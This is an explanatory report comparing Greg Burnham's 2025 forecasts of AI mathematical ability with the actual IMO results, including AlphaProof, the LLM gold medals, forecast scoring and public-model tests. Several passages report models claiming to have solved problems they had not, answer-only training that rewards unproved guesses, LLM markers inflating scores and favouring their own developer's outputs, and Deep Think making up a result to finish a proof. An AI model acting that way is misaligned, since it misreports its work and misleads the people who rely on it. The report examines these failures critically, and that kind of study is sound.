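# Greg Burnham's 2025 forecasts of AI mathematical ability, compared with the International Mathematical Olympiad results

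## What was being tested, and what could AI do before July 2025?

In July 2025 Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, published numerical forecasts of how AI would do at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Epoch AI describes itself in *Making sense of AI* as a data-first research nonprofit. The forecasts appeared in its weekly newsletter, which Erdil (2024) had introduced seven months earlier in *Announcing Gradient Updates* as commentary on one topic per issue. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, the newsletter's writers give their own views, which Epoch AI as a whole does not necessarily share.

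On 7 August, after OpenAI and Google had both announced gold-medal scores, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that people had learned little from the medals. On 17 October, three months after the olympiad, he published an essay estimating how much of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems with short answers, the models of the day could solve at all. The October essay was therefore not a forecast of the olympiad results.

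The abilities described below date from early July 2025, and AI has since far surpassed them. By September 2026, Epoch AI was testing systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved that August, according to its *AI in math* page.

### The contest and its marks

Each country sends up to six students to the IMO, and each student works alone. They sit two 4.5-hour sessions on consecutive days, with three problems in each. Human markers grade the proof for each problem from 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a student who finds the right answer without proving it gets at most 1 point.

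Each day's problems usually run from easy to hard. Problems 1 and 4 (P1 and P4) are the easiest, P2 and P5 are of medium difficulty, and P3 and P6 can be difficult even for professional mathematicians.

Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, silver to the next 16% and bronze to the next 24%, so the score needed for a medal depends on how the other students do. Burnham noted in Epoch AI's July essay that four complete solutions were enough for gold in 3 of the 10 years before 2025, while the other years took five. In 2024 the gold cutoff was 29 points, one more than four complete solutions earn. Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" for AI because people and machines find different things hard. If an exam had many problems that were hard for students but easy for machines, an AI system could win gold with abilities it already had.

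To compare problems across years, Burnham used the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), the personal ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) rates problems in steps of 5 from 0 to 60, though few go above 50. A 5 is the easiest problem suitable for an IMO, a 25 fits comfortably as Problem 2 or 5, a 40 is too hard for either position, and a 50 is "brutal". The ratings measure difficulty for a well-trained student in a timed exam. They include the work of carrying out the details, so a problem that can be solved by a long but routine calculation can still rate high. A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a problem needs a new idea, which is what Burnham most wanted to know.

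Chen himself complained in *MOHS was a mistake* (2024) that the scale had set off endless arguments among students, who are also often badly wrong when they guess how many contestants solved a problem, though he told one reader that it was fine as a rough way to pick problems. Burnham relies on it more heavily. In Epoch AI's August essay, he conceded that the ratings are subjective but thought them as close to an authoritative expert opinion as one could get.

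### AlphaProof in 2024

Before July 2025, the best AI result at the IMO was from the 2024 contest. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that contest's six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold.

AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), writes formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes next steps based on what remains to be proved, a tree search tries sequences of them, and Lean accepts or rejects the result. The system trained on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had produced from a million problems written in ordinary language,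 and it learned from each proof or disproof that Lean accepted. If it fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on those before trying again.

The conditions differed from those of the contest. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and one solution took minutes but others took up to three days. Burnham was not concerned about the extra time because he thought engineers can usually speed up a system that can solve a problem at all. He also gave little weight to AlphaGeometry 2, which works only on Euclidean geometry and solved P4 in 19 seconds.

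| 2024 problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof solved it |
| P2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof solved it |
| P3 | Combinatorics | 45 | No solution |
| P4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| P5 | Combinatorics | 35 | No solution |
| P6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof solved it |

How hard the problems were for humans does not explain this pattern. AlphaProof solved P6, which only five contestants solved, but failed on P5, where about a third of contestants got full marks. Both of its failures were in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, where problems tend to require little background knowledge and a good deal of invention. By Chen's ratings, 2024 was one of only three IMOs out of the ten from 2015 to 2024 with two combinatorics problems rated 35 or above.

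### Why language models lagged on proofs

Before July 2025, large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, were excellent at contests that ask only for an answer but did poorly on proofs. *MathArena*, a project that runs models on new contests before the problems can leak into training data, tested them on four answer-only contests from 2025. OpenAI's o3 averaged 87.6%, and *MathArena* (2025) reports that the leading models beat the top 1% of human entrants in every contest for which it had human scores. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for proofs and has the same format as the IMO, the same models scored below 25%.

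In the USAMO test reported in *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models four times on each of the six problems, and experienced olympiad contestants marked the proofs out of 7. A version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3. Nearly all the points came from P1 and P4, the two problems Chen rates lowest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any other problem, including P5, which Chen rates at only 20.

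Burnham said that public LLMs could solve P1 and P4 but not the other problems. This slightly overstates their performance on P4, where even the best model averaged 5.3 points, but he expected reliability to improve with scale.

One sign of stronger ability came in May 2025, when Google announced that Deep Think, a then unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons for longer, had also solved P2 of the USAMO, which Chen rates at 30. Burnham found the solution reasonably human-like. He thought it took careful use of background knowledge and some depth, but no great creativity, and he compared the problem to P2 of the 2024 IMO. A small experiment on that IMO problem suggests that public models were not far behind. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, on the blog lemmata, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high failed to solve it in about a dozen tries, but produced a valid proof when told to consider remainders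 on division by ab + 1, the key idea.

Burnham attributed the weakness at proofs to training. Developers improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training strengthens whatever led to a match. Because the program does not check the argument, a model that tries a few small cases, spots a pattern and assumes it always holds receives the full reward whenever the pattern happens to be right. The same approach earns almost no points at an olympiad.

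The USAMO scripts fit this account. Petrov and colleagues found that models generalized patterns from small cases without proof, and boxed a final answer on problems that didn't call for one. On P5, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, but then boxed only the number 2. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants typically know whether they have. This doesn't prove the cause, because nobody retrained a model differently to see if the habits went away.

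Rewarding good proofs directly was also hard, because it requires a reliable marker. When Petrov and colleagues had LLMs mark proofs using the grading scheme and a correct solution, the LLMs inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. One marker, o4-mini, gave scores closer to the human judges' but favoured solutions from OpenAI's own models. AlphaProof did not have this problem, because Lean checks its proofs.

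### Grinding and creativity

Burnham cared how a system solved a problem, not only whether it did. He thought the harder IMO problems require some mix of abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (finding something new where known techniques fall short) and depth (carrying out many steps). What he called a "grind it out" solution is correct but relies on long routine calculation or case-checking, so it has plenty of depth but little abstraction or creativity. He suspected that most mathematicians would see such reasoning as a dead end on interesting problems.

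His main example was P6 of 2024. It concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of two equations holds.

The first equation is f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, and the second is f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies. The answer is 2.

People approach this problem by proving general facts about f and building on them. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). With some work one can show that f never takes the same value twice, which gives f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) in either equation then leads to f(−f(x)) = −x, so f takes every rational value and has an inverse, and f(r) + f(−r) equals f(r) − f⁻¹(r). The harder half is showing that this difference takes at most one value other than 0, and finding a function for which it takes a nonzero value.

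AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over, in what amounts to a long and tedious case analysis. Burnham pointed out that none of the seven solutions to P6 in the organisers' marking guide looks like AlphaProof's.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to mark the 2024 solutions, was more impressed. In Google DeepMind's announcement, he praised the program for finding "a non-obvious construction" and said this was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. He did not say there which problem he meant, but P6 does require a construction (the example function), and Burnham's account of the case-checking omits it.

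P5, which AlphaProof did not solve, is about a snail called Turbo on a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. Turbo walks from the top row towards the bottom, returns to the top whenever he meets a monster, and remembers what he has seen. The problem asks how many attempts he needs to be certain of reaching the last row. Trying the columns one by one could take 2023 attempts. The answer is 3, which Chen (2024) calls surprising in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*.

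Two attempts cannot be enough, because Turbo may meet a monster as soon as he enters the second row on his first attempt, and another as soon as he enters the third row on his second. To succeed in three, he uses the first attempt to walk along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster is not at the edge, he can step around it on the left or the right to reach the column below it, which is free of monsters. Both ways pass through the third row, which has only one monster, so at least one is open.

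If the first monster is in a corner, Turbo goes down a staircase leading away from it. He either reaches the bottom or meets a second monster. If he meets one, the rest of its row must be safe, so on the third attempt he follows that row back to the first monster's column and walks straight down.

No theorem helps with any of this. The solver has to understand the puzzle from scratch, which is roughly what Burnham meant by creativity.

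However, AlphaProof may have failed P5 for reasons other than a lack of creativity. According to lemmata, Google DeepMind staff needed more than a day just to state the problem in Lean, where a "strategy" is awkward to define. AlphaProof also depended on a language model to suggest possible answers before it could try to prove one, and the suggestions may not have included the correct answer, 3. When lemmata asked o4-mini-high for 300 likely answers, 3 was not among them.

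LLMs also failed on P5, and Lean can't explain their failure because they work in ordinary language. Burnham ran o4-mini-high on the problem 100 times without getting a solution, and lemmata found that LLMs made no progress even when given the answer and asked only for a strategy. Weak spatial reasoning could still explain the failures, since a person would solve P5 by sketching paths on a grid.

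Models also leaned towards calculation on the USAMO. Nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct, and Petrov and colleagues found that all nine relied on brute-force algebra, with no geometric insight. When models could not solve a problem, they often tried the same wrong approach on all four runs.

Burnham admitted that grinding has "a bit of a 'know it when you see it' character". He proposed checking for it by comparing a machine's proof with the organisers' solution guide. The organisers look hard for every angle on a problem, so he reasoned that an AlphaProof proof missing from their guide would probably be uninteresting. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it also counts against any machine proof that is missing from the guide because it is original.

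## What did Burnham predict for the 2025 IMO, and did it happen?

Burnham made four numerical forecasts, two about AlphaProof and two about LLMs. The LLMs did better than he expected. Two of them solved five of the six problems, and his forecasts had implied at most a 5% chance of that. Google published no 2025 result for AlphaProof, so the two forecasts about it have no official outcome.

### The forecasts

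In Epoch AI's July essay, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold. Almost all of that came from a scenario where the contest had at most one hard combinatorics problem and AlphaProof ground out solutions to five or six problems. He gave it only a 5% chance of "impressing us with its creativity", which would mean solving problems that can't be solved by grinding, even if it slipped up on an easier one. He thought broadly the same of any system designed to write formal proofs.

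Both AlphaProof numbers were conditional on Google releasing the results. Burnham thought it might not, because he had heard very little about the system since the 2024 contest. In a footnote, he added that Google might publish only an impressive score, which would make gold more common among published results than among all results. He wasn't sure how to allow for this. He said his numbers really described how Google's best system of this kind would do, whether or not the results were released, so they were probably too low as forecasts conditional on release.

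Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one LLM "gets 3 IMO problems". He expected such a score to earn bronze or silver, and he thought Deep Think was the model most likely to reach it. He gave only a 5% chance that any LLM would solve P3 or P6 or produce "a qualitatively creative solution".

Burnham's 60% forecast left a 40% chance that no LLM would solve three problems, a result that would not have clearly improved on the two USAMO problems that public models could already solve. Burnham expected the count to depend on P2 and P5. LLMs could solve four problems if both could be solved through careful use of background knowledge, but might solve only two if both required the kind of invention that the Turbo problem did in 2024.

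He also said the most likely outcome might be that AlphaProof would win gold with help from some favourable geometry problems, that LLMs would advance by solving P2 or P5, and that neither would show clear evidence of creative problem-solving.

Burnham discussed an LLM winning gold as one possible outcome. He wrote that gold or silver would mean LLMs were improving at proofs and had probably closed some of the gap with AlphaProof, but would otherwise have limited relevance. Gold was also possible without solving P3 or P6, since four solutions are enough in some years.

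### Two gold-medal scores from LLMs

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental LLM had performed at gold-medal level. According to the copy of the announcement in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on the scores. The model earned 35 of 42 points, with full marks on P1 to P5 and nothing on P6.

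In an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Wei said that some of the proofs were five or ten pages long. The model did not attempt an answer to P6, and Wei saw this as progress because models often give wrong answers to problems they can't solve. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu said that letting the model think for hours had produced surprising gains.

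On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35 by solving P1 to P5 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It too worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit, and it explored several possible solutions in parallel before answering. Google had trained this version on additional theorem-proving data, given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the markers found the proofs clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

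Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that no AI system had reached the gold threshold before. The 2025 threshold was 35 points, and either model would have missed gold with one point fewer. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and Scientific American counted 26 who scored higher than the models.

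The IMO officially marked Google's proofs but did not verify how Google produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reported Dolinar's statement that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used, whether people had helped, and whether the result could be repeated. For both results, those details come only from the companies themselves.

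### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI had not entered the IMO's official assessment of AI systems, and critics accused it of drawing attention from the students by announcing first. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the IMO's board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Harmonic, a smaller company that took part, said the board had asked participants to wait until 28 July, though Google received permission to publish a week earlier. One of the P6 coordinators said the jury and coordinators generally felt that OpenAI's conduct was "rude and inappropriate".

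Noam Brown of OpenAI disputed this. In statements Willison collected in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Brown said that OpenAI had spoken to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said the IMO never offered a version that allowed them.

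The mathematician Terence Tao raised an objection that applied to any company's result. He pointed out that students would score very differently if they had several days, could work on a problem together, or had a team leader who submitted only their best solutions. A leader might also silently withdraw the team if nobody found a good solution, a problem Burnham raised in his footnote about Google. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been public before the contest.

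These disputes matter little for Burnham's forecasts. Google's officially marked proofs covered the same five problems, so his LLM forecasts would have come out the same way even if OpenAI had announced nothing.

### AlphaProof's absence and Harmonic's result

Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google's 2025 approach was "based purely on natural language", and that work on AlphaProof was continuing separately. A paper on AlphaProof appeared in *Nature* that November, but the press release carried by Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still gave AlphaProof's IMO result as the silver-medal standard of 2024. The condition on Burnham's AlphaProof forecasts was therefore not met. Google's silence is only weak evidence that AlphaProof would have done badly, because the company already had a gold-medal score from a model that needed no translation into Lean.

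The nearest substitute is Harmonic's system Aristotle, which also writes proofs in Lean. On 28 July, Harmonic released computer-checked proofs of P1 to P5 in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. The LLMs had solved the same five problems.

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes how the system drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into small intermediate claims and translates those into Lean. A search program then tries to prove each claim, and the system revises its list if the main result remains unproved. It also retrains itself on its own attempts. A separate program handles geometry. As with AlphaProof, people translated the problem statements by hand.

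Aristotle fits Burnham's description of a system designed to write formal proofs, and its gold came in the scenario he had described, with only one hard combinatorics problem. But it is an imperfect stand-in for the system he named, because he gave 70% to that system alone, and the chance that at least one of several companies succeeds is higher. Companies that fail may also not report their results.

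Whether Aristotle was creative is harder to judge. P1 asks about lines that pass through a triangle of grid points. A typical proof uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to state in Lean. Aristotle instead found an algebraic argument using permutations that leave no item in its original place. The Harmonic Team had seen few human proofs like it. But the difficulty of doing geometry in Lean explains this choice at least as well as creativity does.

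On P5, a game between two players, Aristotle analysed the players' strategies using a function that does not appear in the problem, f(k) = k√2/(2k − 1). This step was useful, but olympiad proofs often define such quantities. Burnham's only comment on Harmonic in Epoch AI's August essay was that it could not claim to have solved a harder new IMO problem than AlphaProof had.

### How the forecasts scored

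The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Two of Burnham's forecasts get very different scores depending on how one reads them.

| Forecast | Probability | Reading | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM gets three problems | 60% | At least three problems | Yes | 0.16 |
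| An LLM gets three problems | 60% | A bronze or silver medal | No | 0.36 |
| An LLM is creative or solves P3 or P6 | 5% | As worded | Yes | 0.9025 |
| An LLM is creative or solves P3 or P6 | 5% | "P3" just means a hard problem | No | 0.0025 |
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | As worded | No result | None |
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Aristotle as a substitute | Yes | 0.09 |
| AlphaProof impresses with its creativity | 5% | As worded | No result | None |
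| AlphaProof impresses with its creativity | 5% | Aristotle as a substitute | Probably not | 0.0025 |

"At least three" is the more natural reading of the 60% forecast, since Burnham was asking whether LLMs would reach three. But the medals he said he expected did not include gold.

The 5% forecast for LLMs affects the average score much more. Under the "at least three" reading, the average is 0.53 if this forecast is taken as worded, or 0.08 if P3 only stood for a hard problem. That looser reading of P3 also depends on Burnham's later judgement that none of the solutions was creative.

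There is a good case that Burnham meant a hard problem. He introduced the forecast by saying he had seen little evidence that LLMs could solve "harder IMO problems", and he expected any solution to P3 or P6 to be long and to show a big advance in proof-writing. The 2025 P3 was unusually easy for its position. But he named the problem by its position, and he could have allowed for an easy P3. If an easy P3 comes up about once in ten years and an LLM has an even chance of solving it, that alone accounts for the whole 5%.

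Taken literally, the forecast gave at most a 5% chance to what actually happened, an LLM solving five problems. P1, P2, P4 and P5 are only four problems, so an LLM that solves five must solve P3 or P6. On the looser reading, that limit doesn't apply, and he gave no probability for a five-problem score.

Burnham's description of the most likely outcome was partly right. He correctly named Deep Think as the most promising LLM. He expected LLMs to solve P2 or P5 in addition to the easy problems, but they solved both, and P3 as well. AlphaProof, which he expected to win gold, did not appear.

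### Burnham's verdict and his readers'

After OpenAI's announcement, Burnham wrote on X that he was "pretty happy with how my predictions are holding up". He noted that the model had solved exactly as many problems as gold required and had missed only the one hard combinatorics problem. He wrote that the result meant LLMs had improved at proofs, adding, "I didn't expect that so soon." He called it clear progress but "not *too* surprising", and said the main question was still whether the solutions were creative.

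Burnham's satisfaction makes sense if "predictions" includes his advice about how to interpret a medal. He had warned that an AI might win gold by solving problems that needed little creativity, and he thought that might have happened. His satisfaction is harder to reconcile with his probabilities, because the event he rated at 5% had just occurred.

Readers on the forum LessWrong split along similar lines. One called the July essay's arguments "so prescient" and quoted the passage that gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, though AlphaProof did not take part. Another replied that the gold had gone to a more general model, and quoted the 5% forecast to argue that the result was "entirely unexpected". A third commenter best explained the disagreement, saying that it was reasonable to expect gold from a system like AlphaProof, but that people should not confuse that forecast with the one for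 a general LLM.

In Epoch AI's August essay, Burnham referred to his July article but did not mention any of the four probabilities or say how they turned out.

### Other forecasts

Before the contest, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 38% chance that an AI would win gold at the 2025 IMO. The rules of *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed any AI system to use either Lean or ordinary language, but it had to keep to the human time limits. According to a LessWrong commenter, the price fell from about 50% to about 26% in the last week because no company had said it was trying.

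A probability of 38% gives a Brier score of about 0.38 for the gold that followed. Burnham's 70% is compatible with the 38% because it assumed that Google would publish a result, and he did not regard AlphaProof's extra time as important. Leaving aside other systems and the time limit, someone who accepted his 70% and thought there was a 54% chance that Google would publish would also arrive at 38%. At least one Manifold user also thought something like AlphaProof was the most likely winner.

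The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made their forecasts much earlier. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the four IMOs from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. Treating his forecast as exactly 16% gives Brier scores of about 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. They forecast more than three years ahead, with far less evidence, so these scores don't show that Burnham was the better forecaster.

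Their conditions also differed from his. Christiano later listed them in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which stood at 45% before the 2025 contest. The company had to build its system before the contest, follow the time limits and win gold without partial credit. Either kind of proof counted, and Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. Yudkowsky had originally spoken more loosely of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano confirmed after the contest that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved to yes.

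Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those four IMOs, and he fixed in advance how to identify that problem. It would be P3 if P6 was geometry, or if P3 was combinatorics and P6 was algebra. Otherwise it would be P6. AlphaProof solved P6 in 2024, but this did not count because the hardest problem under the rule was P3, which it failed to solve. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was P6, which none of the gold-medal systems solved. If Burnham had used this rule instead of "P3 or P6", his 5% event would not have happened, at least by his own judgement that the solutions were not creative.

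## Did the gold medals show a new mathematical ability?

Burnham thought the contest could not show whether the models had a new mathematical ability. In Epoch AI's August essay, he argued that five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. He allowed that the new models might have new abilities that these problems happened not to reveal. His argument drew first on statistics about the problems and then on the proofs.

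### The difficulty ratings

| 2025 problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Burnham's view of the problem | The gold-medal LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight settles it | Got around the geometry with algebra |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | A total grind | Ground through it |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Took the human route |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Took the human route |
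| P5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Took the human route |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Long, and needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

The 2025 contest had one hard problem instead of the usual two. By Chen's ratings, only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were "brutal". The contestants' scores are largely consistent with these ratings. Of all the P3s and P6s since 2000, the 2025 P3 had by far the highest average score and the 2025 P6 had the fourth lowest.

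In May, Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, so Burnham saw nothing new in solving problems rated 5 to 25. The contest also couldn't show whether LLMs had caught up with AlphaProof, which in 2024 had solved a problem rated 40, because none of the contest's problems were of similar difficulty.

The weakness of this argument is that Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, not machines. When MathArena tested public models on the 2025 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved P3, rated 25, but no model solved P1, rated 5. The gold-medal models did solve P1, and Chen's ratings don't reflect this difference between them and the public models.

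### What the proofs looked like

P1 concerns a triangle of grid points with n points along each side, where n is at least 3. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many lines can be sunny when n different lines cover all the points, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

The key insight is that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's boundary contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. Removing the line along the side leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this reduces the puzzle to n = 3, which can be checked by hand.

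Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, but both LLMs needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thought they couldn't directly see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle, and he guessed that extra thinking time had let them find another way to prove it.

P3 concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds, and the answer is 4. Chen's reference solution has five stages, each of which has a short proof:

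1. Setting a = b = n shows that f(n) divides n^n. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is a power of p.
2. Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. To see this, suppose f(p) > 1 for some prime p. Setting a = p and using Fermat's little theorem (b^p and b leave the same remainder on division by p) shows that p divides b − f(b) for every b. If infinitely many primes behave this way, b − f(b) must be 0. If only finitely many do, then f(q) = 1 for every large prime q, so p divides q − 1 for all of them. That is impossible if p is odd.
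3. In the second case, f(n) is always a power of 2. If an odd prime r divided f(n), setting a = n and b = r would show that r divides r^n − 1, which is impossible.
4. If n is odd, f(n) divides an odd number, so it must be 1. If n is even, setting a = n and b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is four times the largest one that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n.
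5. The bound is reached when f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for every other even n.

Solving the problem mostly involves choosing values to substitute, and primes are a natural choice because the problem is about divisibility. Burnham wrote that LLMs had been good at this for a while. Both gold-medal models took the same approach, with small variations. OpenAI's proof was oddly terse, but Burnham found its logic entirely human-like.

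The task in P6 is to find the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4048 tiles. The best arrangement takes only 2112 and depends on the fact that 2025 is 45 squared. The solver must find it and prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Burnham thought this required a great deal of creativity, abstraction and depth all at once, and he would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind.

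### Reliability

Burnham did give the models credit for reliability. They could submit only one solution to each problem, and they solved five without logical gaps. He found this especially interesting because computers can't automatically check proofs in ordinary language, although mathematicians have clear standards for them. If LLMs can learn to meet such standards, they might do the same in other fields where people recognise good work but can't write a program to check it.

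This was a large change from the USAMO test a few months earlier, when public models almost always presented their answers as correct, though few were. However, Deep Think explored several solutions in parallel before making its single submission.

Reliability and new reasoning ability are hard to separate in long proofs, though Burnham treated them as separate. If each step of a 50-step proof has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole proof is right about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 60%. A more reliable model can therefore write deeper proofs, and Burnham had said depth was one of three things the harder problems need.

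### OpenAI's larger claims

OpenAI claimed much more for its result. In the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Wei wrote that IMO problems require "a new level of sustained creative thinking" compared with earlier benchmarks. Wei said OpenAI had reached this level through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time when answering, without a narrow method built for the contest. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a team of three did the work in two months, using techniques for tasks that are hard to verify.

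The claim about creativity is weak as applied to these five problems, because it describes what IMO problems demand in general and the model couldn't solve P6, the 2025 problem that most clearly demanded creativity. Wei's team also acknowledged a wide gap between contest problems and research breakthroughs.

The claim about the method is stronger, and Burnham's argument doesn't refute it. A new training method could matter a great deal even if the proofs it produced were ordinary, especially as earlier training had rewarded only final answers. One commenter in LessWrong's *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* objected that proofs are not a good example of a hard-to-verify task, and asked for results in a field that is. Burnham thought proofs were hard for a computer to check but fairly easy for a trained person. On either view, success on olympiad proofs is only modest evidence that the method would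 work for tasks where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### How close were public models?

Burnham's best evidence that little had changed came from publicly available models. MathArena had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each problem four times. In each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the graders. It solved P3 at least once and earned substantial partial credit on P4 and P5, where MathArena thought the remaining errors were relatively minor. Burnham inferred that extra computing time alone could take a public model much of the way to gold.

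Burnham also mentioned a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who claimed to have got the full gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, using only a scaffold (a program that organises repeated calls to a model). He noted that nobody had independently verified this and that the professor had not registered the method in advance. Registering a method in advance matters because someone who builds a scaffold after the contest can keep adjusting it until it works on those six problems.

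A large gap remained. Even with the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% overall, compared with 83% for the gold-medal models, and *MathArena* reports that all the models it tested scored below 40%. The evidence supports Burnham's view that public models already had many of the necessary skills, but it doesn't show that turning those skills into five complete proofs was a minor improvement.

### Did Burnham change his test?

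Burnham applied the "hard problems" test after he had seen the ratings, which could look like changing his standard after the fact. He didn't change his standard on creativity, since his July essay had already warned that gold in a contest like this one might take little of it.

Burnham was less consistent about what counted as progress for LLMs. In July, in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, he set their baseline at the two USAMO problems they could already solve, and wrote, "Progress means doing better than that." Solving five IMO problems is clearly better. In August, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, he set a higher standard, partly because of how public models had done on the 2025 IMO, which he could not have known in July. The August title is fair about creativity but too dismissive of the progress in writing proofs.

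### Tests of Deep Think after the contest

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of Deep Think on harder problems and reported the results in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned the work, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The public version was a variation of the gold-medal model and was weaker at olympiad problems. By Google's assessment, it scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, enough for a bronze medal.

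Epoch AI gave the model the two problems from the 2024 IMO that Burnham had discussed in July, P5 (the Turbo puzzle) and P6, ten times each. It never solved either. Both problems were public before the model's training data ended, so a correct solution might have come from memory, but the failures are still informative.

On P5, Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four attempts, but the reasoning was wrong every time. It sent Turbo down two adjacent columns and then argued that Turbo must have a successful third attempt, without saying what it was. In four other attempts, Deep Think answered 2022. On P6, it answered 1 instead of 2 in nine attempts. In the tenth, it found a function showing that 2 was possible, but it made up a result to finish the proof. It often proved the standard first facts about the function, as a person would, but made no progress on the unusual expression f(r)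 + f(−r).

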